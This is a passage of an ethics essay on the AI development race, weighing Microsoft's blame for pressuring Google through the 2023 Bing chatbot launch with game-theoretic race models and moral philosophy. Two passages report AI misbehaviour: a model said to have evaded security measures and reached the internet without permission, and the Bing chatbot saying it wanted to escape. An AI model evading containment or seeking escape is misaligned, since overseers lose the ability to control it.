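In an example with invented figures, Google sells 10 million advertisements at $5 each, and each costs it $2 to serve. It then cuts the price to $4. Existing advertisers save $10 million, which Google loses. Google also sells 2 million more advertisements to buyers who value them at $4.50 each. Those buyers gain $1 million, and Google earns $4 million from them after serving costs.

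In the other case, Google skips the last three months of a review. Releasing the chatbot early is worth $5 million to Google and $1 million to its users. But the review would have caught a fault that has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm. If that happens, Google will bear $20 million of the harm through compensation and lost business, and the other $80 million will fall on people who never used the chatbot, such as victims of fraud committed with its help. On average, the fault costs Google $2 million and outsiders $8 million.

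| Average gain or loss | Price cut | Shortened review |
|---|---|---|
| Google | −$6 million | +$3 million |
| Its customers | +$11 million | +$1 million |
| People outside the market | 0 | −$8 million |
| Total | +$5 million | −$4 million |

The price cut hurts Google, and it may hurt Microsoft if some of the new buyers come from Bing, but customers gain more than these competitors lose. Heath's licence exists for this kind of response. The shortened review, by contrast, makes money for Google only because other people carry most of the risk. If Google had to pay for all the harm, it would finish the review.

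Heath and Applbaum can still disagree about particular cases. If early release were worth $12 million to Google instead of $5 million, the shortened review would produce a net gain of $3 million. An efficiency-based approach could then accept it, at least if Google compensated the people it harmed. Applbaum would ask how the harm could be justified to those people if Google didn't compensate them, since someone else gets the profit.

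The test has two limits. First, almost every product burdens outsiders in some way (the early bakery wakes its neighbours), so it matters how large the burden is and how much the profit depends on it. Second, harm to users isn't automatically fair just because they chose the product. Someone who relies on a chatbot's false medical answer usually can't know how well the company tested the chatbot, so Heath's rule about information applies.

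### Leaving safety to regulators

Microsoft's defender can reply that if shortened reviews endanger the public, governments should set a minimum standard and enforce it against everyone. Regulators answer to voters, while a company that invents its own standard may get it wrong or use it as an excuse for a slow product. It would be even stranger for Microsoft to supervise Google's reviews. On this view, each firm can then compete as hard as it likes within the rules.

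Calling it ordinary competition is a good answer in an industry that has rules. When two builders bid for a school, one can offer a very low price without worrying that the other will respond by building thinner walls, because the building code sets the thickness and an inspector checks it. The code limits the competition to price, speed and design. Without a code, the same low bid would put pressure on the other builder to make the walls thinner.

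In early 2023 AI was much closer to the second situation. The European Union's AI Act was still a draft and became law only in 2024. In the United States no federal law required a safety review before a company released a chatbot. The government's National Institute of Standards and Technology had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks twelve days before the Bing launch. Laws on privacy, defamation and consumer protection did apply and gave both companies some reason to be careful. But those laws mostly take effect after harm is done, and nobody yet knew how courts would apply them to a language model.

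It is hard to believe a defender who says that lawmakers had considered the matter and decided to leave companies free, when most of the public had first encountered this kind of product only ten weeks earlier. Heath argues that the law is always slow and rather blunt, so managers have to respect the purpose of good regulation even before anyone has written it. A firm that lobbies against safety regulation also loses the right to say that safety is the regulator's business.

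### How far the defence extends

The defence covers most of what Microsoft openly did. Microsoft was entitled to launch a rival search engine, accept thinner margins, and dare Google to do better. Wanting to force Google to respond doesn't change this, provided Google could respond by offering a better or cheaper service. Nadella said Google "will have to innovate", which is a response of that kind, and Google had the money and researchers to do it.

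The argument that this is ordinary competition doesn't cover haste that puts other people at risk. If Microsoft cut short its own testing to be first, the benefits of competition don't excuse that, however badly the search market needed a challenger. The same applies to Google if it cut short its testing.

Provocation falls in between, because the provoker doesn't shorten the rival's review. Heath's rules deal with a firm's own profits, and Microsoft had little to gain from Google's carelessness itself. A natural extension of the rules would also bar a firm from pressing others to exploit a market failure. For example, a supermarket can't call it ordinary bargaining when it demands a price that it knows its supplier can meet only by dumping waste. But it does nothing wrong if it asks for a low price that an efficient supplier could meet honestly.

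Whether Microsoft's provocation was ordinary competition depends on the response it wanted or foresaw from Google. Google could meet the challenge honestly if it had enough time, and Nadella set no deadline. But Google was still under time pressure, because users could switch to Bing within weeks and Microsoft promised something new every day. If Microsoft wanted Google to improve, the provocation was ordinary competition and can't add to Microsoft's blame. If Microsoft wanted it to rush, or saw that Google could keep up only by cutting safety work and pressed on anyway, Microsoft can't defend the provocation as ordinary competition.

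## The case that the race had no author

Microsoft's critic and its defender both assume that the company's conduct is what should be judged. Someone might reply that Google and everyone else would have hurried anyway, and that Nadella's remarks only coincided with the race. On this view, the race is like a concert where a few people near the front stand up and the people behind them have to stand too, until everyone is standing and nobody sees any better than before. None of them wanted that outcome.

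AI developers may each hurry because they expect the others to hurry and would lose users and investors by waiting. A more modest chief executive at Microsoft would have faced the same market in February 2023 and probably launched much the same product. On this view, the race comes from these incentives rather than from any firm's intention.

This claim is about causes, and it could be true without clearing anyone of blame. Incentives explain a lot of insurance fraud, and people still blame the fraudsters. But if the claim is true, a critic who calls Microsoft the author of the race overstates what one company could do.

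### A model with no first mover

The best-known formal version of the idea is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

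A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the cut brings in εse/μ. But with n teams, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at s = μ/(en). This gives

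risk of disaster = 1 − μ/(en)

whenever μ is smaller than en. If μ is larger, every team takes full precautions. The table applies the formula with μ set at 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

More teams, more enmity and a lower μ therefore all increase the danger. A lower μ does so because skill then counts for less and cutting corners for more. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information also increases the danger. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% when the teams learn either their own capabilities or everyone's. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, presents a newer model with partly opposite results. In it, hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to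 keep to a slower pace, and a high enough risk of shared disaster rules out perpetual racing.

The race in *Racing to the Precipice* has no instigator because the model gives every team the same motives and has them all choose their safety levels at the same time. The model also takes the number of teams and their enmity as given, but outside the model people change both. Anyone who founds a new laboratory adds a team. A public taunt might increase enmity, and in the model's two-team case, raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the risk of disaster from zero to about 17%.

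The model also suits some races better than others, because it assumes that coming first matters enormously. In search, for example, the second-best engine can still make billions of dollars a year.

### When a taunt makes a difference

Two games with invented payoffs show when a public challenge could matter. In both, two firms decide at the same time whether to be careful or race. One is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by racing whatever the other does. The other is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

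| Payoff to a firm | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: firm is careful | 3 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: firm races | 4 | 2 |
| Stag hunt: firm is careful | 4 | 1 |
| Stag hunt: firm races | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm's payoff is 1 higher if it races than if it is careful, whatever its rival does. A taunt that only changes what the firm believes about its rival's plans therefore doesn't change its best choice. Both firms race and get 2 each, though each would get 3 if both were careful. If the AI market is like this, the race would have happened even if Nadella had praised Google.

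In the stag hunt, a firm's best choice depends on the probability, p, that it assigns to the rival being careful. Care yields 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, on average, while racing yields 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Care is at least as good as racing when p is 50% or more. At 60%, care yields 2.8 and racing 2.6, but at 40%, care yields 2.2 and racing 2.4.

Suppose both firms' estimates start at 60% and both firms are careful. One of them, the challenger, then announces that a race has begun, and the other's estimate falls to 40%. The second firm decides to race, and the challenger, expecting this, races too. Each now gets 2 instead of 4, although the technology, costs and customers have not changed. In this market the challenger did start the race, because neither firm would have raced without the announcement.

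A dare can also work through embarrassment. If a firm that ignores a public challenge looks timid and loses 0.5 as a result, it will be careful only if it is at least 75% sure that its rival will be too. If it loses 1, it has to be certain.

With these stag hunt payoffs, however, a firm loses by provoking its rival, so it would do so only by mistake. If the critic is right that a firm provoked its rival on purpose, the payoff table must leave out something the firm gains from the rival's response. Microsoft may have had such a gain, since Nadella forecast that Google would have to defend margins that Microsoft could afford to lose.

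Nobody has measured the real payoffs, so it is uncertain which game the AI developers were playing. In the hypothetical market described earlier in the case against Microsoft, Google faces a stag hunt, but a large enough reward for being the only one to hurry would turn it into a prisoner's dilemma.

In the laboratory experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This suggests that expectations about rivals matter. The result doesn't rule out a prisoner's dilemma, because people who play one repeatedly also tend to copy their opponent's last move. The finding about players who are behind fits Microsoft, which had been far behind in search for years, at least as well as it fits Google.

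Even in a stag hunt, Nadella's words may have added little to what Google could already see. Microsoft had launched a product, which was better evidence of its plans than a boast. His remarks, particularly his promise to bring out new things every day, could still have affected what Google expected next.

### Provocation by a third party

*The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), by the economists Baliga and Sjöström, models how public messages start conflicts. Two leaders each choose an aggressive or a peaceful action. Some leaders are always aggressive and some are always peaceful, but moderates do what they expect the other side to do. A third person, the provocateur, can only send a public message. One example is Ariel Sharon, then an Israeli opposition politician, whose visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in September 2000 helped set off the Second Intifada.

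The provocateur wants the leader of his own country to be aggressive, and he knows that leader's temperament. He speaks out only if the leader is a moderate who would otherwise stay peaceful but will turn aggressive out of fear. The foreign leader hears the message, infers that aggression is coming and prepares for it. The leader at home expects this and becomes aggressive too, so both leaders' expectations prove correct. The provocateur's silence also does some harm, because the foreign leader infers from it that he is probably not facing a nervous moderate, who might have kept the peace. Both leaders would be better off without the provocateur, whatever their temperaments.

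This works only if aggression by one side makes aggression more attractive to the other. In the stag hunt above, a rival's decision to race lowers a careful firm's payoff by 3 and a racing firm's by only 1, so fear of a racing rival is a reason to race. In the prisoner's dilemma, it lowers both payoffs by 2, so fear doesn't affect the choice. If aggression instead makes the other side back down, a hawkish provocateur can't manipulate anyone.

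Baliga and Sjöström's result is a serious problem for the view that a race has no author if everyone in it is following incentives. Both leaders in their model follow their incentives throughout, but the provocateur still causes a conflict that might not otherwise have happened.

It doesn't follow that Microsoft did the same. Sharon was not the one deciding how Israel's government would act, whereas Microsoft was one of the two competitors and had a product on the market. Baliga and Sjöström also report that in their earlier work, messages between the two opponents could make conflict less likely. Their model shows that talk can start a race under some conditions, but it can't show that Nadella's did.

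### Young on blame and shared responsibility

Even if the race had no author, its participants might still have duties because of it. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed an account of such duties for harms that result from many people following ordinary rules. Her main example was clothing sweatshops. One American department store bought from more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, through layers of importers and subcontractors, and no single buyer or seller decided the workers' conditions.

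Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, contrasts two ways of holding people responsible. Her liability model is ordinary blame for a past harm. It applies to the people whose actions caused the harm, provided they acted voluntarily and knew enough about what they were doing. Under her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure shares a responsibility to work together to change it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. This model also allows criticism of practices that everyone regards as normal, such as spending more on advertising clothes than on the people who make them.

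Like AI developers, the factory owners in Young's example point to their competitors. They claim they can't afford better conditions because less scrupulous firms would undersell them. Young thinks there is sometimes truth in this, and it is a familiar argument for labour laws that bind every employer. But she still blames managers who harass workers or break the law. She says structural responsibility should supplement the liability model, not replace it.

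Young offers little support for the view that nobody is to blame for an AI race. She describes the contributors to a structural injustice as people who neither directed the process nor intended its outcomes. That may fit a firm that wanted more customers and paid no attention to the effect on its rivals. But if Microsoft meant to make Google hurry, it intended part of the outcome, and the liability model applies to that part.

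Critics have worried that talk of shared responsibility lets the guilty off lightly. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that Young's model plays down American voters' culpability for re-electing George W. Bush during the Iraq war. A similar worry arises in AI, since a company that helped speed up the race would rather discuss the system than its own decision about when to launch.

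Young's account is more useful for working out what blameless firms should do. A race among chatbot makers may not be an injustice in her sense, which requires large groups to face domination or deprivation. But her reasoning still applies to people who bear the risks of a hurried release without having a say in it. Even if Microsoft was blameless in February 2023, it would still have had to help make the race safer, for example by supporting rules that bind all developers. Young also cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill's view that those who can do more have greater obligations, which would make Microsoft's obligations among the greatest.

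### Who started it

The start of the AI race is hard to identify from the industry's history. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December, partly as a counterweight to Google, which had bought the London laboratory DeepMind the year before. Facebook had reportedly tried to buy DeepMind too.

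Microsoft's involvement also began with fear of Google. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed Nadella and Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead. He thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning. The next month Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI. The email became public in 2024 through the Justice Department's search case against Google.

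The New York Times later reported that OpenAI's executives hurried to release ChatGPT partly because they worried that a rival would release a chatbot first. Microsoft released its Bing chatbot ten weeks after ChatGPT. At every stage someone could point to an earlier move by someone else, as Nadella could with Google.

The answer also depends on the race in question. Developers were competing to *build* powerful systems by 2015, or at the latest by 2019, when Microsoft was trying to catch up. The rush to *release* chatbots began in earnest with ChatGPT. Microsoft came late to both, though it was early to add a chatbot to a search engine.

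A firm can be to blame for continuing a race it didn't start, even if each firm in this long chain was responding to the one before and any choice of a starting point is arbitrary. Similarly, when a feud between two families has lasted four generations, the man who carried out the latest killing is a murderer, though nobody may remember the first one.

Adding people to the chain also doesn't leave less blame for each. If three salesmen tell a customer the same lie, each has told a whole lie. But a long chain does affect how much difference each firm made and how much it could foresee. In 2015, Altman and Musk could not have predicted the Bing launch, but they made it possible by founding OpenAI. Nadella joined when other firms were already moving, so his launch probably mattered less to the race, but he knew far more about where things were heading. Joining later can therefore reduce a firm's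 blame for what it changed while increasing its blame for what it knew.

Most steps in this chain also weren't really provocations, though others reacted to them. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, and nothing in the 2015 message suggests that they wanted Google to speed up. Scott's email was private, so it couldn't have provoked a rival. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview and didn't publicly challenge anyone. Of the steps described here, only the Bing launch came with a public statement that the firm wanted a competitor to respond. This sets Microsoft apart, but it doesn't mean that the race started in February 2023.

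Given the race's long history, any blame for it falls on several firms, in unequal shares. That history is strong evidence against Microsoft being the race's sole author, but it is hardly any evidence against the claim that Microsoft behaved worse than it had to.

### Firms that held back

A defender can make the bolder claim that the race was inevitable. This could mean either that no firm was able to hold back or that the race would have happened even if some firms had. Cases of restraint are evidence against the first reading, but not necessarily against the second.

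Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, is the clearest early case. By its own account, it trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research rather than releasing it. The company said it didn't want to speed up progress in AI. Google had also kept a chatbot from the public. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT and Bing changed the market.

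Anthropic, a young company that badly needed customers, could therefore wait without being ruined. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described it as currently winning the AI race. But its restraint in 2022 didn't prevent the race, since OpenAI released a chatbot within months. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a general version of this problem, the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious of several developers who can each act alone may determine the outcome for everyone.

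Developers showed more restraint in 2026. By August, the technology writer Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, was comparing the leading developers to racing drivers under a yellow flag, who must slow down and may not overtake, though he noted that no formal agreement required the developers to hold back. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security measures and reached the internet without permission.

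The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a commercial "race to the bottom" was making the risks worse, and that the whole industry had to improve its models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Altman agreed and promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI, while Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. Its headline attributes the race to several leaders, two of whom, Altman and Musk, had co-founded OpenAI to keep Google from developing advanced AI first.

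Governments were less receptive. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected the slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's development.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He called this very substantial in a race where the leading American firms are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also adopted a trial rule to wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to help improve later ones. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded the same day by proposing limits on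 how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz notes that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

If racing were always the best choice, as in the prisoner's dilemma, a firm that cared only about its own payoff would not have delayed alone, as Anthropic did. Either Anthropic's payoffs were different or it cared about something else. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the Chinese edition of a Ukrainian report, recounts a Semafor editor's argument that slowing down suits the laboratories because each new model costs so much more than the last. If he is right, developers may get their best result when they are all careful, which would make the situation closer to a stag hunt.

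In a stag hunt, a public promise to be careful can make rivals more confident that waiting is safe, whereas a taunt makes them less confident. But a firm planning to race would also want its rivals to be careful, so it has the same reason to make the promise. A delay that sets the firm back is more convincing than a statement, and outside evaluators could check whether a firm is keeping its promise.

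The restraint of 2026 was still limited. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller research projects during the delay, and Amodei said that only a law could ensure that everyone complied. Competition law is another obstacle, and the Chinese edition reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether competitors could lawfully slow down together. So defenders of the structural view are right that the pressure on each firm is real and that firms can't easily remove it themselves.

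But people made the structure, and they can change it. Karpf accepts that technology tends to follow the money, but argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation affects what makes money. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) likewise says that the risk of disaster depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern AI, and rejects the idea that the chance is fixed.

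None of this proves what was possible in February 2023, when the systems were weaker and a slowdown had much less support among developers. Microsoft's position is better evidence. It was one of the richest companies in the world, search was a small part of its business, and its share of the search market had been tiny for years. If it had waited several more months, it might have lost its best chance in a decade to take users from Google, but it would not have been in danger.

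## What Microsoft intended, and whether saying so makes it worse

Microsoft could have waited without endangering itself, so its blame depends partly on why it went ahead. Nadella said he wanted Google to respond, but Google could respond by spending more, moving sooner or testing less, and Microsoft might have wanted one of these but not the others.

### What the plan needed from Google

One way to tell an intended effect from a foreseen one is to ask whether the plan would have failed without it. Microsoft's stated plan relied on searches becoming more expensive, which it could afford better than Google could. The table shows how that plan would have fared under four possible responses.

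| Google's response | Do margins fall across the market? | Can Microsoft win users? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only if Google loses most of its users | Yes, for as long as Google does nothing |
| Costly and careful, after a year | Yes, a year later | Yes, during that year |
| Costly and careful, within weeks | Yes, soon | Perhaps a few |
| Costly and careless, within weeks | Yes, soon | Perhaps a few, and more if Google's product fails |

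A careful response from Google would have cut its margins as much as a careless one, so Microsoft's plan could work without carelessness. At most, then, Microsoft foresaw unsafe haste at Google rather than intending it.

Google's costly response is different, because Nadella's prediction about margins largely depended on it. Microsoft could also have gained if Google did nothing, but that doesn't make the response unintended. A general who attacks a town from two sides intends both attacks, even if one would be enough.

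Whether Microsoft wanted Google to respond quickly is less clear. A slow response would have given Microsoft more time to win users, and margins would still have fallen if Google had responded a year later. This is a problem for a critic who accuses Microsoft of inducing Google to race, since racing means haste. The critic can reply that Nadella wanted people to see Google dance, which suggests he wanted a fairly prompt response. But he could have wanted that without wanting a careless one.

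Microsoft might also have welcomed a failure at Google, but that wouldn't show that it intended one. Nothing Nadella said in launch week suggests that he was counting on a bad product from Google.

It is uncertain whether Microsoft foresaw that Google would rush unsafely. Later that February, The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* warned that the launch could lead Google to release immature AI models too early. Gary Marcus, an AI expert, wrote that Microsoft had forced Google "to abandon their own caution", as Mollman (2023) reports in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*. Both comments came after Bing's problems had become public, but Microsoft's executives knew the technology and their competitor far better than most commentators did. They probably saw at least a chance that Google would cut corners on safety. If they saw only a chance and ignored it, they were reckless,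 which is usually less serious than going ahead while expecting harm.

### Why a foreseen effect still needs a justification

The doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral theology, is the best-known account of why it matters whether an effect is intended or only foreseen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a 1949 version with four conditions. The act must be good or neutral in itself. The agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one. The bad effect must not be the means to the good one. The agent must have a serious enough reason for allowing the bad effect.

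If the harm in question is Google's carelessness, Microsoft's launch meets the first three conditions. Launching a search engine is at least morally neutral, Microsoft wanted revenue and a better product, and it could get both without Google being careless.

The fourth condition is harder to meet. A better search engine might justify a small risk to strangers, but it is a poor reason for a large one, especially if Microsoft could have gained most of the benefit while putting less pressure on Google. It could, for example, have launched the same product without promising something new every day. Even if a defender shows that Google's haste was only a side effect, they still have to show that the launch was worth the risk.

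### Whether the two effects can be separated

A critic may object that the distinction is too convenient. Philosophers often test it with two bomber pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians to frighten their government into surrendering. The tactical bomber destroys a weapons factory, knowing the explosion will kill just as many civilians nearby. Under the doctrine, the first bombing is wrong and the second may be permissible.

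But the terror bomber can reply, in an argument the philosopher Jonathan Bennett made famous, that he only needed the civilians to *seem* dead until the war ended, so their actual deaths were a side effect. This is an example of the "closeness problem", which *The Doctrine of Double Effect* describes as the difficulty of telling which of an action's closely related parts the agent intended. If agents may describe their means this narrowly, the doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive", as McMahan (1994) puts it in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*.

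Microsoft could use the same trick and say that it needed only Google's costs to rise, and that a new Google chatbot was merely how this might happen. By that reasoning, Microsoft intended no response at all, which is absurd given what Nadella said. A critic can make the opposite mistake of counting everything that came with Google's response as part of what Microsoft wanted.

The problem is less severe here than in the bombing case. The bomb that makes the civilians seem dead also kills them, whereas Google could spend heavily on conversational search and still test it properly. How easily Google could do both depends mostly on how much time it had. Suppose a theatre owner dares a rival to put on a bigger show. If the rival's stage collapses because nobody inspected it, the owner didn't intend the collapse. But if he dares the rival to open by Friday, and nobody could build a safe stage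 by then, it hardly helps him to say that he wanted only the show. Microsoft's case falls between these two, but it is closer to the one without a deadline.

### Quinn on using people

The American philosopher Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, answers the terror bomber's reply with a version of the doctrine that doesn't require the agent to intend the harm itself. It is enough that the agent meant to affect someone and that doing so will harm them. The terror bomber meant the explosion to affect the civilians, so the doctrine applies to him whatever he says about their deaths. Quinn thinks such choices are harder to justify than those that harm people as a side effect, because the agent presumes that the victims are available for his purposes.

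Microsoft certainly meant to affect Google and expected it to lose money. But as Mill argued, a company has no right to be spared losses to a competitor's better product, so Google has little to complain about here.

The people whom a hurried Google chatbot might harm have a better complaint, but it isn't that Microsoft used them, because its plan would have worked equally well if none of them had existed. They are like the civilians near the factory. Quinn's argument therefore gives little support to the charge that Microsoft wrongly induced Google to race.

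It applies more naturally to Bing's own users. Nadella said on launch day that developers would not align AI with human preferences in a lab and had to do it "out in the world" (Fortune, 2023). Mehdi told Axios that month, "You have to get it out and test it with people" (quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*). Microsoft therefore meant to involve users in its testing, and it could expect some of them to have bad experiences.

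Microsoft can reasonably answer that the first users had joined a waiting list for a preview, that they could close the window, and that most bad conversations did them little harm. The Decoder also considers the view that large AI models can benefit society only if companies develop them together with society. But people who sign up to try a search engine haven't necessarily agreed to help find its flaws, and users' consent doesn't cover anyone else the chatbot might harm.

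Quinn's version also has problems. Reibetanz (1998), in *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*, points out that people can do apparently permissible things for the reasons Quinn objects to. A third pilot might bomb the factory, as the tactical bomber does, but secretly hope that the civilian deaths will cause panic. If the bad reason makes terror bombing wrong, it should make this raid wrong too. Yet if the raid was permissible for the tactical bomber, it is odd to say that it becomes wrong because a different pilot is flying the plane.

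### Scanlon on permissibility and blame

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon would say that the third pilot's raid may be permissible even though his reasons are terrible. *Moral Dimensions* (Scanlon 2008) argues that the doctrine of double effect seems right because people confuse judgements about whether an act is permissible with judgements about how the agent decided to do it.

A commander deciding whether to allow a raid on a factory needs to know how important the factory is, how many people live nearby and whether there is a safer way to destroy it. She doesn't need to know what the pilot hopes for. On Scanlon's view, terror bombing is wrong because there is no military target whose destruction could justify the deaths, not because of the pilot's intentions.

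An agent's reasons affect what Scanlon calls the *meaning* of an act, which is what the agent's willingness to act that way signifies for other people. We blame people in response to that meaning. In *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, Gibbard gives the example of a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture purely for the good publicity. The tyrant does what morality requires, but the man he spares has learned something alarming about him and has good reason not to trust him.

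Intentions can still affect permissibility in some cases. In a review also titled *Moral Dimensions*, Grover summarises the book's claim as that permissibility "rarely" depends on the agent's reasons. One kind of exception is when an intention shows what the agent will do next. For example, if Microsoft wanted Google under pressure, it was likely to keep adding pressure when Google slowed down, and anyone judging the launch could count that as part of the risk.

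Under Scanlon's distinction, Microsoft's defenders and critics are answering different questions, so their views don't conflict. The defenders ask whether Microsoft was allowed to launch Bing when it did. That depends on how well Microsoft had tested the product, how useful it was and what the launch was likely to lead to, and hardly at all on Nadella's wish to see Google dance. The critics ask how much to blame Microsoft, which depends directly on his reasons.

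The distinction also makes it matter less for blame whether an effect was intended or only foreseen. A driver who speeds past a school doesn't intend to hit anyone, but people blame him because the children's safety made no difference to his decision. Similarly, if Microsoft expected Google to cut its testing and gave no thought to the people this would endanger, its indifference is a reason to blame it, even though it didn't intend to endanger them. If it did think about them and reasonably judged the risk small, it deserves much less blame.

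This account allows people to blame a firm that did nothing impermissible, and someone could object that this makes blame too easy. But blame in this sense can be fairly mild. It means judging that someone's attitudes have damaged their relations with others, and changing one's own attitude accordingly, for instance by trusting them less. Suppose Microsoft had taken every proper care and still regarded the public's safety as Google's problem. It would have done nothing wrong for that attitude to make worse, but regulators would have good reason to trust its next promise less.

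### The testimony of October 2023

All of this assumes that Nadella meant what he said. Testifying in the Google search case in October 2023, he seemed to take some of it back. Asked about his earlier enthusiasm for AI in search, he replied, "let's call it the exuberance of someone who has like 3% share", and added that he might get to 3.5%, according to Axios' *Microsoft CEO decries "vicious cycle" of Google search dominance* (2023). The Decoder links this answer to his invitation to Google to dance.

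If Nadella really hoped for only half a percentage point, the dance line looks more like a small competitor's joke than part of a strategy. Google would hardly need to change its whole business over so small a loss. Half a point was still worth about $1 billion a year in revenue to Microsoft, by its own estimate. Nadella also testified that Microsoft had added AI to promote Bing and give it an edge against Google, according to Washington Examiner's *Microsoft CEO testifies artificial intelligence will help Google hold search monopoly* (2023). That describes a plan to win users, which would have worked better if Google had not responded.

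Kevin Scott's 2019 email worrying about Google's lead fits this description too. A company that wants to catch up has no obvious need for its rival to move faster.

Nadella had an interest, as a witness against Google, in sounding weak, which is a reason not to put too much weight on his testimony. *Satya Nadella wanted to make Google dance* (Oreskovic, 2023) compares him to a basketball player who falls over to win a foul.

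The other reason is that "exuberance" mainly concerns how well Nadella had expected to do. According to Thurrott's *Satya Nadella Testifies in U.S. v. Google*, he also spoke of his "early exuberance about an opportunity that we may have here". People can be too optimistic about getting something they sincerely want. Nadella didn't tell the court that he had never wanted Google to respond, and his launch-week remarks about margins were too specific to come only from high spirits.

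The testimony makes it less likely that forcing Google to respond was central to the launch, but Nadella probably still wanted a response and was pleased to say so.

### What Microsoft knew about the risks

Nadella's public remarks say little about how Microsoft weighed the risks, but internal records and the chatbot's own behaviour say more.

The most quoted evidence is an email by Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive. According to an April 2023 New York Times report, excerpted in *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!*, Schillace wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run just because it started first, sometimes by a matter of weeks.

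This is almost a textbook statement of the reasoning behind an AI race, but Schillace sent the email in March 2023, the month after the Bing launch. He was also one executive among many, and he was writing about problems Microsoft could fix later, so he may still have worried about those it couldn't. The email shows how at least one senior person was thinking once the race had intensified, but it is weak evidence of what Microsoft planned in February.

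A less famous recording is better evidence of Microsoft's intent because it predates both ChatGPT and Bing's chatbot. In October 2022 Microsoft cut its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles, to about seven people. The team had peaked at about 30 in 2020. John Montgomery, a Microsoft vice president, told the remaining members that the pressure from Scott and Nadella to get OpenAI's models to customers "at a very high speed" was "very very high", according to audio that Platformer obtained and quoted in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. The company disbanded the team in March 2023. Microsoft replied that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI across its product teams and its Office of Responsible AI, and Platformer accepts that three other groups were still working on the issue. The recording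 shows that top management wanted speed before ChatGPT made everyone hurry, but it doesn't show how much testing Microsoft gave up to get it.

Microsoft had also been warned. The New York Times reported that in 2022 the company's ethicists and other employees wrote that the technology behind a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had advised Microsoft to move more slowly and had warned it about the "perils of rushing to integrate" the technology without more training. The Hong Kong computer security centre HKCERT reproduced that wording. OpenAI's warning is hard to dismiss because it had built the model and wanted the partnership to succeed.

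After the launch, the chatbot called itself Sydney and told New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him, that he wasn't happily married and that it wanted to escape from the search engine. Scott told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab".

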